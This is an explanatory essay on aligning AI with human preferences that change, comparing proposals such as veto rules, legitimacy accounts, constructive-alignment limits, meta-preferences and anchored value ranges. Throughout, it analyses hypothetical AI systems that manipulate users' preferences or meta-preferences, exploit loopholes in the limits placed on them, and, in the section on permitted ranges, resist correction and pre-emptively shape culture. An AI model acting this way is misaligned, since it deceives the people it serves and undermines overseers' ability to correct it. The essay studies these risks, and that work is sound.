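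This reply makes the proposal safer but less useful. The more uncertain the AI is, the fewer instructions it has, and it is likely to be most uncertain about how people's values should develop. While it waited, it would still affect those values by answering questions and doing its other work.

The result would also be hard to check. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have two ways to find out what an idealised person would want. They can correct a real person's answers for every bias, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed is impossible from behaviour alone, or they can put the person in the ideal state and ask, which nobody knows how to do.

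Showing the outcome to someone alive today isn't a reliable test either. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the future the AI plans and approve or reject it. But he imagines Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. Many would have been horrified by the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Letting present-day people veto whatever shocks them would tie the AI to the preferences of one time again, but without a veto they have to trust a calculation they can't check. Arbital concludes that the whole idea is too difficult for a first attempt at superintelligence, and recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks.

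### Giving every version of a person a veto

The last of the seven objectives avoids choosing between someone's different selves. It requires a plan to be *unambiguously desirable*, which means that every preference state the person could reach scores the plan at least as high as doing nothing:

expected score of the plan under θ ≥ expected score of inaction under θ, for every θ

From the plans that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any preference state without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues designed this rule to allow good influence. It also avoids comparing scores across preference states, because it compares the plans separately for each state.

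They illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to do either. The Taylor who cooks would have preferred cooking and the Taylor who teaches would have preferred teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that remaining stuck is the worst outcome. The AI is therefore allowed to encourage either career.

Bob's selves don't agree in this way. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 100 by natural Bob's preferences and −1,000 by those of Bob the conspiracy theorist. If the AI shows him the material just once, the conspiracy theorist's total improves to −800, but natural Bob's falls to −10, so natural Bob vetoes the plan. He also vetoes every other plan that includes the material. That leaves only inaction, which the conspiracy theorist considers the worst possible plan. This result seems right for Bob, but Diana has the same scores,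 so her trainer is never allowed to nudge her.

The veto extends to every preference state that the AI could produce, including those it never would. If the AI could persuade a patient to hate being healthy, that hypothetical version of him could block a plan to cure him. An AI with more power over people's minds could produce more such states, so it would be permitted to do less.

The rule can also be too permissive. It would let the AI make Charlie anxious about dehydration so that he drinks two units of water instead of one. Whether he aims for two, three or four units, he scores drinking two above drinking one, so none of his selves objects. This seems to happen because each self holds its own level of worry constant when comparing the plans, so the comparison leaves out the harm of becoming more worried.

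Treating inaction as the safe option is easier to defend for a new system than for one that people already depend on. A social media feed has to show something, and a therapy chatbot that did nothing would be pointless. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can't do anything unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. That advice is reasonable for an app that spreads conspiracy theories, but it would be harder to accept for Diana's trainer, since people pay human trainers to push them when they don't feel like exercising.

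Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change. Better data wouldn't remove the problem, because they already assume that the AI knows everyone's preferences and how those preferences would change. Designers must either limit an AI to actions that are good by every standard, and risk having it do very little, or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk being wrong.

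Carroll and colleagues don't recommend one risk over the other, but they are cautiously optimistic that designers can build AI assistants that strike an acceptable balance. When friends' and relatives' preferences change, people usually help them in ways everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of whose judgement should count. Societies also still make collective decisions, even though theorists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences can meet every reasonable requirement.

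## Which ways of changing someone's preferences are acceptable?

A man falls asleep at a jazz concert, but his friend's enthusiasm makes him suspect he is missing something. He listens carefully for several weeks, finds it hard at first, and ends up loving the music. A woman who was just as indifferent to jazz joins a cult that worships it, and its leaders use psychological pressure and drugs until she loves it too. Both now have the same preference, but most people would object only to how she acquired hers.

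The objectives in the previous section can't tell these cases apart, because they use only the scores each version of a person gives to a plan. Another approach is to judge a change by how it came about.

### Who was in control?

On one account, a change in values is *legitimate* if the person largely caused it themselves and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The man could have given up on jazz at any point. The woman may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to stop.

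Ways of changing someone's preferences can be more or less acceptable. Someone with no opinion about jazz might see dozens of recommended videos about it and be obsessed a few weeks later. Nobody drugged or threatened them, but they didn't set out to like jazz, and a company chose the videos for its own profit, perhaps in ways that encourage compulsive viewing.

With this account, nobody has to decide whether loving jazz is good, or whether to trust the person's judgement before or after the change. It also gives sensible answers in the earlier examples. Diana's trainer may nudge her to exercise if she hired it and can switch it off. An AI may help Derek become a poet, but may not keep him writing poetry once he wants to stop. The AI that showed Bob conspiracy material whenever he stopped believing acted illegitimately, because it prevented him from reversing the change.

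But control over a change can be hard to define. A depressed patient may freely choose to take a drug without choosing its effect, because they don't know it will cause psychosis in their case. Or suppose someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more murderous. Taking it would make him more willing to take another, so he might first sign a contract that limits what his later self may do. The contract is a sensible precaution, but it seems to count against his control over the change because his later self couldn't change course.

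The account also rules out some changes that many people would welcome. Pressing a button that made everyone on Earth hate war would be illegitimate unless each person could choose the change and back out of it. Defenders of the account can accept this implication, because an AI that could override people's control for good ends could also do it for bad ones.

### When people stop noticing

Being free to change course is of little use to people who no longer notice reasons to do so. What people value guides what they pay attention to, and an explicit measure of a value narrows that attention. When a school sums up education as a grade average, for example, pupils and teachers may pay less attention to curiosity, which the average leaves out. People discover what a measure has missed by noticing things outside it, so narrower attention makes the omission harder to find. The measure gradually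 replaces what it was meant to capture, and people may entirely stop valuing what it left out.

(Measures are still useful. A grade average lets a university compare pupils who took different subjects because it leaves out most of the detail.)

AI could strengthen this effect. A manager reading job applications may see a candidate with an unusual background and realise the firm should have been looking for such people all along. An AI that ranks applications by the firm's existing criteria would put that candidate near the bottom, and the manager might never see the application. In private life, an assistant that suggests hobbies based on someone's known tastes could likewise keep them from coming across hobbies that would change those tastes.

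A fixed specification has this problem too, because any record of someone's preferences is incomplete. An AI could follow the record without lying to the person or pressuring them. The person would be free to correct the record, but would come across fewer and fewer things that might prompt them to. Designers could reduce the risk by having the AI regularly suggest things the record doesn't favour.

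*Constructive Alignment* cites research finding that recommendation algorithms make people's consumption more alike over time and narrow the range of what they come across, without making them more satisfied. These findings don't establish that users became less able to revise their values.

### Four layers and five limits

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, who presented *Constructive Alignment* at a workshop in January 2026, argue that AI will inevitably influence what people want. They therefore propose limits on that influence instead of trying to prevent it.

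In Kanwal and Tran's model, a person's preference state θ has four layers, ranging from short-term wants to broad values. A father might want to go home, want to work overtime to earn more, think of himself as a devoted parent, and value other people's welfare at the same time. The AI estimates how a plan would affect his well-being over a *trajectory* τ, which includes what happens in the world and how his preferences and beliefs develop. It then looks for the best plan that stays within five limits, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences, although in practice designers would choose them.

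The coherence limit restricts conflict between the layers:

the sum over all steps t of γᵗ × D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε₁

D measures how strongly the layers conflict over what to do in situation sₜ, which includes the state of the world and the person's beliefs. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. The tolerance ε₁ is the most conflict the designers accept.

Suppose the tolerance is 3 and the AI's plan has the father working so much overtime that D is 0.5 every week. If γ is 1, the total exceeds 3 in the seventh week, so the plan breaks the limit. If γ is 0.8, the total never exceeds 2.5, so the AI could keep him in conflict for the rest of his life without breaking the limit.

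The formula also doesn't specify how to resolve a conflict. Kanwal and Tran want the AI to help people revise their practical goals to fit their deeper commitments, so the father would cut his hours. But the conflict would also disappear if he stopped caring about his family.

The endorsement limit requires the person to accept what happened when they look back on it:

Q(τ; θₙ) ≤ ε₂

Here θₙ is the person's preference state at the last step, n. Q measures how dissatisfied they are with the trajectory at that point, and is high if they would have preferred a readily available alternative. The tolerance ε₂ is the most dissatisfaction the designers accept.

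### Would a manipulated person object?

The endorsement limit gives Derek some protection that a fixed specification didn't. If the AI has made him a poet and he hates it at the end of the year, Q is high and the plan breaks the limit.

The test doesn't protect Bob. If the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist, he will look back and not want to change anything, so Q is 0 and the plan passes even if the designers tolerate no dissatisfaction.

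This limit is less dangerous than scoring plans by final preferences, because leaving Bob alone also satisfies it and it doesn't reward the AI for converting him. But it won't prevent the change if the AI estimates that he would be happier as a conspiracy theorist. It could also give an AI a reason to manipulate people, since an AI with a plan that someone would resent can satisfy the limit by changing them until they approve. With Derek, the AI would only have to stop encouraging him just before the end, as under the final objective. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a longer period. That would rule out the last-minute change but wouldn't help Bob, who approves for as long as the AI keeps showing him the material.

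Evidence from real conversations suggests that users' approval is a poor safeguard in the short term. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the potential to distort users' beliefs or take over their value judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems got a thumbs-up more often than average.

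Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". That supports asking people later instead of immediately. But Sharma and colleagues also found users who had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude validated, and who then acted on those beliefs. People who still hold such beliefs have no reason to report regret, so waiting longer may not reveal the harm.

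### Do the other limits close the gap?

The limit that would help Bob most concerns facts. For every belief b that shapes someone's preferences, Kanwal and Tran require that

the expected error in b at step t + 1 ≤ the error in b at step t

If the conspiracy theories are false, an AI that persuades Bob of them breaks this limit. But the limit covers only factual errors, so an AI could still teach the residents of the smog-filled city to enjoy smog by pairing it with music and good company, without telling them anything false about what smog does to their lungs.

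The limit aimed most directly at manipulation caps the size of a change. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's plan π with those under a baseline plan π₀:

Δ(t) = the distance between the expected θₜ under π and the expected θₜ under π₀

The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must not exceed a budget B, and Δ(t) must not exceed δ at any step. Kanwal and Tran intend the second cap to slow changes down. But as written, the cap limits how far someone may be from the baseline, so the AI could move them the full distance δ in one step.

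Using expected preferences creates another loophole. Suppose a voter would stay at 0 on a political scale from −10 to 10 without the AI. The AI tosses a coin and turns the voter into an extremist at either −10 or 10. The voter's expected position is still 0, so Δ is 0, even though the AI is certain to produce an extremist. Designers could fix this by comparing the full distribution of outcomes instead of the average.

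Even after that repair, the cap would measure how much someone's preferences changed, not how they were changed. The preferences of the man who taught himself to love jazz and the woman in the cult changed by the same amount. A cap low enough to stop an AI from using the cult's methods would also stop it from introducing people to music as a friend might. The choice of baseline can help. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor could use a human tutor as its baseline. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works for limiting manipulation, but not for people whose existing preferences involve addiction or violence.

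The last limit, empowerment, has no formula. The less certain an AI is about what someone wants, the more it should preserve their options and their capacity to shape their own future. This limit comes closest to the requirement that people be able to change course. But a thoroughly manipulated person may express very consistent preferences, which would make the AI more certain and weaken the limit when the person most needs it.

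The five limits would therefore stop some crude manipulation, such as the kind used to convert Bob. A change could still pass if it stays within the cap and leaves the person content and free of false beliefs. None of the limits explicitly requires the AI to get the person's permission or to stop when asked, so the legitimacy account would be a useful addition. Kanwal and Tran don't present their proposal as a complete solution, and they leave the tolerances and the baseline for others to choose.

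### Changes that don't count

Another proposal, the *damage rule*, is for the AI to ignore preferences that someone created by damaging, deceiving or addicting a person. The AI would still serve what people currently want, but it wouldn't count a craving for heroin that followed a forced dose, so it would gain nothing by causing the craving. The rule also covers damage done by others. If Bob had become a conspiracy theorist because people lied to him, an AI that met him afterwards would disregard the resulting preferences, whereas a fixed specification would record them.

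The rule is attractive because the methods people now use to force large changes in someone's values tend to leave signs of harm. Victims may live in terror of punishment, believe obvious falsehoods or refuse to reason about certain subjects. An AI could look for such signs without judging the values themselves. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point to a similar idea in a draft of the European Union's AI Act. The draft prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm.

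Someone still has to decide what counts as damage. A woman who survives a car crash may be traumatised and spend the rest of her life campaigning for safer roads. The trauma caused her commitment, but most people would think the commitment should count. A government could also use the rule to dismiss its critics as deluded or ill.

An even larger problem is that the rule does not constrain influence that harms nobody. Parents, schools and cultures shape people's values, and no neutral upbringing could show what those values would be without such influence. Even the life of early hunter-gatherers, perhaps the most natural standard, would not solve this, because their cultures varied too and people raised that way would have no views on most modern questions. An AI could therefore steer people towards whichever healthy set of values was easiest to satisfy. Genetic engineering and brain implants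 might one day give it far more sets to choose from without harming anyone. One response is to also limit which preferences people may end up with.

### A pleasant ten-minute conversation

Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, describes a case that is difficult for all three proposals. Almost everyone approves of a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, and most people object to brainwashing someone into obedience. No human can brainwash most people by chatting to them for ten minutes, but an AI might be able to. (Armstrong points out that people have fallen in love in less time.)

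People came to approve of conversation as a way of changing someone's preferences when its influence was weak. We can infer little from that approval about whether they would accept a conversation that could rewrite their goals.

Suppose such an AI talks to a man who enjoys the conversation and is free to leave but never wants to. The change in his preferences appears to meet the requirements for legitimacy. A defender could reply that he wasn't in control because he didn't know what the conversation would do. That seems right, but then his freedom to leave doesn't establish legitimacy unless he also knows the likely effect. The damage rule doesn't apply if the AI neither lied to him nor harmed him. He approves of the change afterwards, so it satisfies the endorsement limit. The cap on influence applies whatever the method, so it might stop the AI, but it would also stop an honest conversation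 that changed his mind as much.

A rule that lists acceptable methods has the same difficulty. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a set of values under which AI should influence people only through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, and not through their psychological weaknesses. An AI that knew which sound arguments would move each listener, and which to leave out, might follow the first part of that rule in every sentence and still steer people's preferences. Under the same set of values, AI should also present several perspectives and encourage people to check what it says. Those requirements would offer more protection, because they limit what the AI can achieve by selecting its arguments.

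One objection to Armstrong's comparison is that brainwashing is wrong for reasons other than its power. A cult that deprives people of sleep does something wrong even if they keep their old beliefs. And some harmless methods are extremely powerful. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers convinces nearly everyone who follows it.

The important difference may be that Euclid's method couldn't also convince people of the opposite. If an AI can use a method to make anyone believe anything, restricting it to that method doesn't limit what it can make people believe, and those beliefs probably don't depend on what is true. Researchers could test a method by having an AI use it to argue for opposite conclusions with two similar groups. If the AI convinced 90% of each group, its success would be no evidence that either conclusion was true. Passing the test wouldn't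 prove a method safe, because an AI that could implant only certain beliefs might still do great harm. The test is also harder to apply to tastes, such as a love of jazz, because they aren't true or false.

The persuasion trials showed that current chatbots are much weaker than the AI in Armstrong's example. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites clinical reports of delusions linked to long conversations with AI, but calls AI agents' ability to reshape preferences "as yet only poorly understood".

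Researchers also disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Philosophers have a similar problem with autonomy, or governing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* reports wide agreement that brainwashing and addiction undermine autonomy, but calls the general distinction between influences that undermine it and those that don't "extremely elusive".

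### Asking people how they want to change

Designers could let each person's meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences) decide which changes are acceptable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that analysing what caused a change can't establish whether the person welcomes it. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them, and so might welcome a recipe feed that changed this taste. For this reason, they criticise the penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested on simulated users, which treats a shift as unnatural if random recommendations wouldn't have produced it.

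Franklin and colleagues add that people have *preference-change preferences*, which are preferences about the method of a change as well as the result. The woman in the cult could be glad that she loves jazz and still object to how she came to love it.

People differ on whether they want AI to influence them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), trying to influence users was the most disliked AI trait, but only 18% of respondents opposed it. Some of them wanted AI to leave decisions to the human, and others worried about bias.

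Armstrong warns that meta-preferences won't be enough, because people would say a ten-minute conversation is fine, and it is hard to tell how much that answer depends on their understanding of the consequences. The best reply is probably to tell people the consequences before asking them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender ask for consent before it shows someone material that would change their preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. A woman might agree to a chat about religion but refuse if told that she would probably leave her church afterwards. This requires an AI that can predict its effect on people and reports it honestly.

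Designers could also ask people about a change in their preferences both before and after it happens. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of asking Facebook's users how much time they would want to spend on the site next month, and suggests also asking afterwards whether they approve of a change. Bob in his natural state would refuse in advance, so asking first covers the case that the endorsement limit misses, as long as the AI meets the person early enough. But a platform may lose money by respecting such answers, and some meta-preferences may be wrong to respect, such as wanting help to become more cruel.

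Designers also cannot avoid deciding which ways of changing preferences are acceptable by deferring to what a person would accept after calm reflection with full information. Franklin and colleagues point out that the choice of those conditions is itself a meta-preference, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

More seriously, an AI can change meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change a person's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with permission. They say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both. But meta-preferences may not stay stable when an AI is trying to change them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy,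 ethical* lists manipulation and social conditioning among the things that can interfere with people's ability to reflect critically on their own desires.

Suppose a woman forbids her AI assistant to influence her religious views. It never mentions religion, but over several weeks it persuades her that open-minded people should welcome every challenge to their beliefs, and she lifts the ban. She could have made a second rule to protect the first, but the AI could then have tried to change her mind about the second rule.

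Designers could prevent this by permanently fixing her rules when she makes them, so that the AI gains nothing by changing her mind about them. But a fixed specification of her meta-preferences carries the same risk of lock-in. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when he first told the AI never to challenge his beliefs, it would have to obey even after he changed his mind.

One compromise would let people change their rules only after a waiting period in which the AI may not discuss the subject. Temporary enthusiasm would have time to fade, and friends would have a chance to object. The wait wouldn't help much against the AI in Armstrong's example if the change it made to someone in ten minutes lasted longer than the wait.

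## Would a permitted range of human preferences work?

Rules about how preferences may change don't limit where they end up. Even if people agreed to every change after calm reflection, their descendants could arrive at values that everyone at the start would have rejected. Some proposals therefore limit the outcome too, either by setting a range that values may not leave or by pulling them back when they move too far.

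### Steering by a weather vane

An AI that follows human values while also affecting them is like a self-driving car with a weather vane on its bonnet, told to drive wherever the vane points. The wind turns the vane, but so does the air rushing past the moving car, so the car partly steers itself. Similarly, the AI gives people what they want, their new lives change what they want, and the AI then follows the new wants.

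This can go badly even if nobody does anything wrong. Suppose a society wants to change one of its own traits that it dislikes. Its AI explains the drawbacks, most people still approve after thinking it over, and the AI makes the change. The AI then serves these changed people, who find something else to improve. After a thousand such steps, their descendants may hold values that the first generation would reject even with a full explanation. It may also be impossible to say which step went too far, just as nobody can say which grain's removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap.

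This is an example of value drift, which LessWrong's *Value Drift* page describes as change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI, often in ways nobody intended. Human values have always drifted, but inherited tendencies such as hunger and a sense of fairness change little between generations, and they tend to draw people back from passing fashions. Gene editing could remove that restraint. A craze for blue cheese would normally fade, but parents who edited their genes to adore it could pass the taste on to their children, and it would last until someone edited it out.

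### How far would values wander?

A *random walk* is a simple model of change without a destination. Suppose a society's values move one unit at each step, in a random direction. Some steps cancel others out, so after n steps the typical distance from the start (strictly, the root mean square) is

√n

The table compares this with two ways of restraining the walk.

| Rule | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 10,000 steps |
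|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 10 | 100 |
| Steps half as long | 5 | 50 |
| A tenth of the distance from the start removed before each step | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Halving the steps only delays the drift. A society that takes half-size steps still gets 100 units away, but needs 40,000 steps instead of 10,000. A pull towards the start works differently because it gets stronger as values move away. The typical distance D levels off when a further step leaves it unchanged:

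D² = (0.9 × D)² + 1

This gives D² = 1 ÷ 0.19 = 5.26, so D is about 2.3, however long the walk continues.

The pull works only if the point it pulls towards stays fixed. If it pulled values towards where they were one step earlier, it would only shorten each step to 0.9, and the distance after 10,000 steps would be 90. An AI that served the average of people's values over the past fifty years would have the same problem, because that average would eventually follow people's values anywhere, though the AI would change course more slowly.

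Nobody has measured the size of a society's steps, and real changes in values aren't purely random. Since the Enlightenment, many societies have moved towards greater equality and concern for more kinds of people. Suppose that, as well as moving randomly, a society moves 0.5 units in one direction at every step. Without the pull, this would take it 50 units in 100 steps. With the pull, it would stop advancing at 5 units, where losing a tenth of its distance cancels the 0.5 units it gains at each step, even if moving further would be moral progress.

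Designers would also need a way to measure the distance between two societies' preferences. They could ask both societies the same ethical questions, weight each question by its importance, and add up the disagreements. But if the societies disagreed on only one question in a hundred, whether slavery is wrong, they would count as very close or very far apart depending on the weight the designers chose for that question.

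### What should the anchor be?

Designers could anchor an AI to the values people held just before superhuman AI arrived. There would be plenty of evidence of those values, because people have posted so many of their opinions online. But those people would have had little reason to form views about technologies that didn't yet exist, such as copying a mind onto a computer. The anchor would also preserve their prejudices. If people in 1800 were wrong about slavery, people in the 2020s may well be wrong about something too.

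An average over everyone who has ever lived would favour the present less. About one in fourteen of those people is alive today, so the dead would get roughly 93% of the weight. Most of them lived before modern science, and many accepted forms of cruelty that people now condemn. Their preferences would also be hard to discover. For example, the AI would have to reconstruct the values of people who lived in North America near the end of the last ice age and left no writing.

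Another possible anchor is the present human gene pool. Only inherited tendencies would count, such as enjoying gardens and the sight of happy children. These have probably changed little in the roughly 300,000 years since our species appeared, so the choice of date would matter much less. Culture would be free to vary wherever those tendencies did not clearly determine a preference.

However, evolution also gave people tendencies that many would rather lose, such as a readiness to see enemies as less than human. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) count arguments that cast doubt on values because of their evolutionary origins among the best empirically motivated arguments for changing values. For example, people may care less about strangers because this helped their ancestors to reproduce. If so, the feeling is poor evidence that strangers matter less.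 Basing the permitted range on the gene pool would make that feeling part of the standard, even though its origin is a reason to question it.

A more elaborate method would use simulated societies as the anchor. The AI would simulate many slightly different histories starting just before superhuman AI, discard those that ended in disaster, and favour values that most of the remaining societies could approve of. But if the simulated societies used the same method themselves, their opinions would converge and they would no longer provide independent judgements. If they didn't use it, they might drift so far apart that their average would mean little.

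### Values that could survive the Stone Age

*Evolved-values learning* is a proposal for an anchor that can move only in some directions. The AI serves people's current values and uses their inherited instincts to break ties. It applies the damage rule, so it ignores values that result from injury or deception. It also ignores values that result from genetic engineering, unless people with the new genes could survive at least as well as hunter-gatherers with Stone Age technology. People adapted to environments other than the African savannah, such as cold forests or even the sea, would qualify.

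Some psychologists think psychopathy, which they estimate affects 2–4% of people, is largely genetic. Suppose they are right and a future society edits the responsible genes out of its children. A small number of psychopaths can do well among trusting people, so under Stone Age conditions the trait would spread again if it reappeared. Removing it therefore fails the test, and the AI must keep giving weight to what the missing psychopaths would have wanted. The change would pass only if the society also made everyone else good at spotting and shunning psychopaths, so that the trait couldn't spread again.

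The other example concerns war, where people find it easier to kill enemies they see as less than human. If one society removed this capacity entirely, it might lose to others that kept it. But suppose it edited its members' genes so that they could dehumanise only people who had clearly dehumanised others first. If every society made this change, nobody would dehumanise others first. Societies that made it would be only slightly slower to prepare for war against one that hadn't. The new trait could survive this competition, so the AI would include the more peaceful values that came with it in the permitted range.

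The proposal does give the AI a boundary that is hard to shift, because arguments can't change which values pass a test of survival. But the test has little to do with whether values are good. If a society became so gentle that it would lose to warlike neighbours in the Stone Age, the AI would disregard its gentleness, even if no such neighbours existed. A defender could answer that humanity should keep the ability to survive without technology in case civilisation collapses. That is a reason for some people to keep the ability, but not for the AI to ignore the values of everyone else.

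The proposal also rules out every change in values that comes from a brain implant. If a man with severe depression gets an implant and wants to see his friends again, the AI would have to serve the wishes he would have had without it, unless its designers classed depression as damage. The test restricts biology much more than culture, so an AI could still change people's preferences a great deal without altering their genes.

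*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* also looks to evolution, defining human values as the preferences that evolution gave us, including a liking for flowers, fairness and temperatures of around 75°F. But it leaves more undecided, because these preferences give only a *partial ordering*, which ranks some outcomes but not others. For example, almost everyone's moral intuitions rank human survival above extinction, but they don't settle how a society should balance individual rights against the good of the group.

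Many utility functions are compatible with a partial ordering of outcomes. Suppose the ordering ranks a quiet city and a musical city above a dead one, but doesn't compare the two living cities. An AI could score the three cities 10, 5 and 0, or 5, 10 and 0, but it couldn't give the dead city the highest score. The permitted range is the set of all scorings that fit the ordering, though its boundary is blurred because people's intuitions differ.

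When evolved preferences no longer suit modern life, as with the craving for sugar and fat, the proposal falls back on something like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, though perhaps only "by a certain distance", which it doesn't specify. It also acknowledges that evolutionary psychology is immature and that much of it consists of plausible but untested stories. At present, the field could probably identify the centre of the range, where nearly everyone agrees, but not its edges.

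### Mountains before people

Armstrong (2013) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, he imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and becomes so. The new version wants to be more compassionate still. Eventually he values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally he gets rid of humans because they damage mountains.

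One remedy is to forbid the step that goes wrong, but that requires identifying it. In the comments, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that agrees to this and then asks which step it is and what general rule prohibits it. Another commenter replied, in effect, that he wasn't clever enough to say and would like the AI to make him a little cleverer, and that the AI would then ask which ways of doing so were safe. Others proposed an answer, but one chose the first step and another the last.

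Armstrong's own answer is to tie every later version to the original. In the 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he suggests that someone might want what they now think is good, what their idealised self would think is good, what that self's idealised self would think is good, and so on.

Suppose five successive versions of Armstrong rate the plan to get rid of humans at −100, −90, −60, −10 and 10 (the scores are invented). An AI that asks only the last version will go ahead. One that adds up all five scores gets −250 and won't. But if every later version also gives 10, another 25 versions will bring the total to zero, and any more will make it positive. The original self therefore needs extra weight. If each version counts half as much as the one before, the first four contribute −161.25, and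 all the later ones together can never add more than 1.25. The plan then stays forbidden permanently, but so does anything else the original Armstrong hated that much, even if he was wrong.

In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong describes a research programme that would combine a person's many partial and conflicting preferences into one utility function. He is wary of accepting a result just because it is self-consistent, since someone could travel arbitrarily far from their original preferences before reaching a consistent set. He wants a result that is both consistent and close to the person's original preferences. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, because a person who is indifferent to everything has no conflicting preferences. But closeness can't mean that the original person can veto every change, because some of their preferences will rest on false beliefs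 and have to change.

Armstrong also considers averaging a person's present preferences with their "reasonable" future ones. He says that under enough pressure he could probably become a Nazi, and that he could also become a saint. He would reject the Nazi's preferences and might endorse the saint's. He has to make that choice at least partly by the standards he holds now, so those standards affect which future preferences count as reasonable, even if future preferences get half the weight.

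Armstrong would also keep people away from situations in which their moral categories break down. This needn't rule out a radically different future. A world without disease would be very different from ours, but we could still recognise the people in it and tell whether they were free. It would be harder to say what freedom meant for a mind that had merged with a thousand others. His later work tries to make such judgements easier. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes the problem of extending a concept sensibly to new circumstances, as physicists did with mass when they adopted special relativity. An AI with an anchor set in the 2020s would need to do this constantly. Physicists could check their new concept of mass against experiments, but there is no comparable check on a new concept of freedom.

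Armstrong doesn't claim to have solved the central problem. He says that people want to keep improving morally, but that he doesn't know how to define this improvement so that it differs from random drift.

### Who sets the range, and can anyone correct it?

Whoever builds the first superhuman AI might set the range for everyone who comes later. That would be a great deal of power, even if they consulted the whole world. Some people would welcome descendants they could barely recognise and others would be horrified by them, so no range would satisfy both groups.

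A mistake in the permitted range would matter less if later generations could correct it, but a range they can move whenever they like doesn't restrain them. Suppose each generation shifts the range's centre by one unit in a random direction. After 10,000 generations, the centre is typically about 100 units from where it started. A narrow range would keep people close to the current centre, but it wouldn't limit how far the centre drifts.

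If nobody can change the permitted range, the founders' mistakes are permanent. By the goal-preservation argument, the AI would resist attempts to change the range, and it might act before anyone tried. If it foresaw that people would want to abolish the range in fifty years, it could influence their education and culture now so that they never came to want this. A range meant to protect people's values from the AI would then give the AI a reason to manipulate those values.

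One commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* proposed that the AI apply only two or three rounds of idealisation to a person's values, which should be too few to lead anywhere terrible. People could raise or lower that number later if their idealised selves approved. This is better than letting people veto every later change based on their present values, because, as the commenter pointed out, a committed racist would use that veto to remain a racist. But the people deciding whether to allow a fourth round would already have gone through three, and those deciding on a fifth would have gone through four, so the compromise makes drift slower and more deliberate but doesn't limit how far it can go.

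Another commenter compared the problem to growing up. Children can foresee that as adults they will care more about work and less about play, and many don't want this to happen. If they could set a permitted range for their adult preferences, they might exclude the ones they would actually grow into. Armstrong's critics could say that he is in the children's position. He could answer that children can hear from adults that growing up went reasonably well, whereas nobody can say this about the values of the year 3000.

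The best permanent limits are probably those that keep other choices open. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* gives special priority to preventing extinction and avoiding other irreversible decisions that people may regret. A rule against extinction hardly restricts what later generations may value, and extinction would leave no one to correct earlier mistakes. But these few limits wouldn't prevent the drift described at the start of this section, since a society could survive for a million years with values that everyone alive today would find repellent.

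### Would the AI push people to the edge?

A range limits how far an AI can move preferences, but the AI can still gain by moving them. Suppose light haze in the smog-filled city gives each resident a satisfaction score of 6, and each unit the AI shifts their tastes towards smog raises that score by 1. Without a limit, an AI with an updating specification shifts their tastes by 4 units and scores 10. If the range allows a shift of only 2, the AI shifts them by 2 and scores 8. This protects the residents better, but the AI still moves them to the edge of the range because they are easiest to please there.

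Designers could replace the hard edge with a penalty that grows with distance from the original tastes, much like the penalty for departing from "safe shifts" in Carroll and colleagues' simulations. If the residents' tastes are d units from where they started, the AI's score might be

6 + d − ½d²

The best distance is now 1, with a score of 6.5. The AI still shifts their tastes a little because the penalty is tiny near the start. A flat penalty of 2 points per unit would remove the gain, since each unit adds only 1 point of satisfaction.

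Now suppose the residents' preferences have moved 3 units toward hazier air over many years, without any influence from the AI. Under the formula, leaving them there scores 6 + 3 − 4.5 = 4.5, and bringing them back to 1 scores 6.5. The AI gains by undoing a change that people made for themselves, which is a mild form of lock-in. A flat penalty would be worse, because the AI would gain by bringing them all the way back to 0.

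Designers could avoid this by penalising only the changes that the AI causes. The AI would then have no reason to undo the residents' own change. But unlike a penalty on distance, this penalty would not limit drift, because people could change themselves as much as they liked. It would also require a baseline, with the difficulties that involves.

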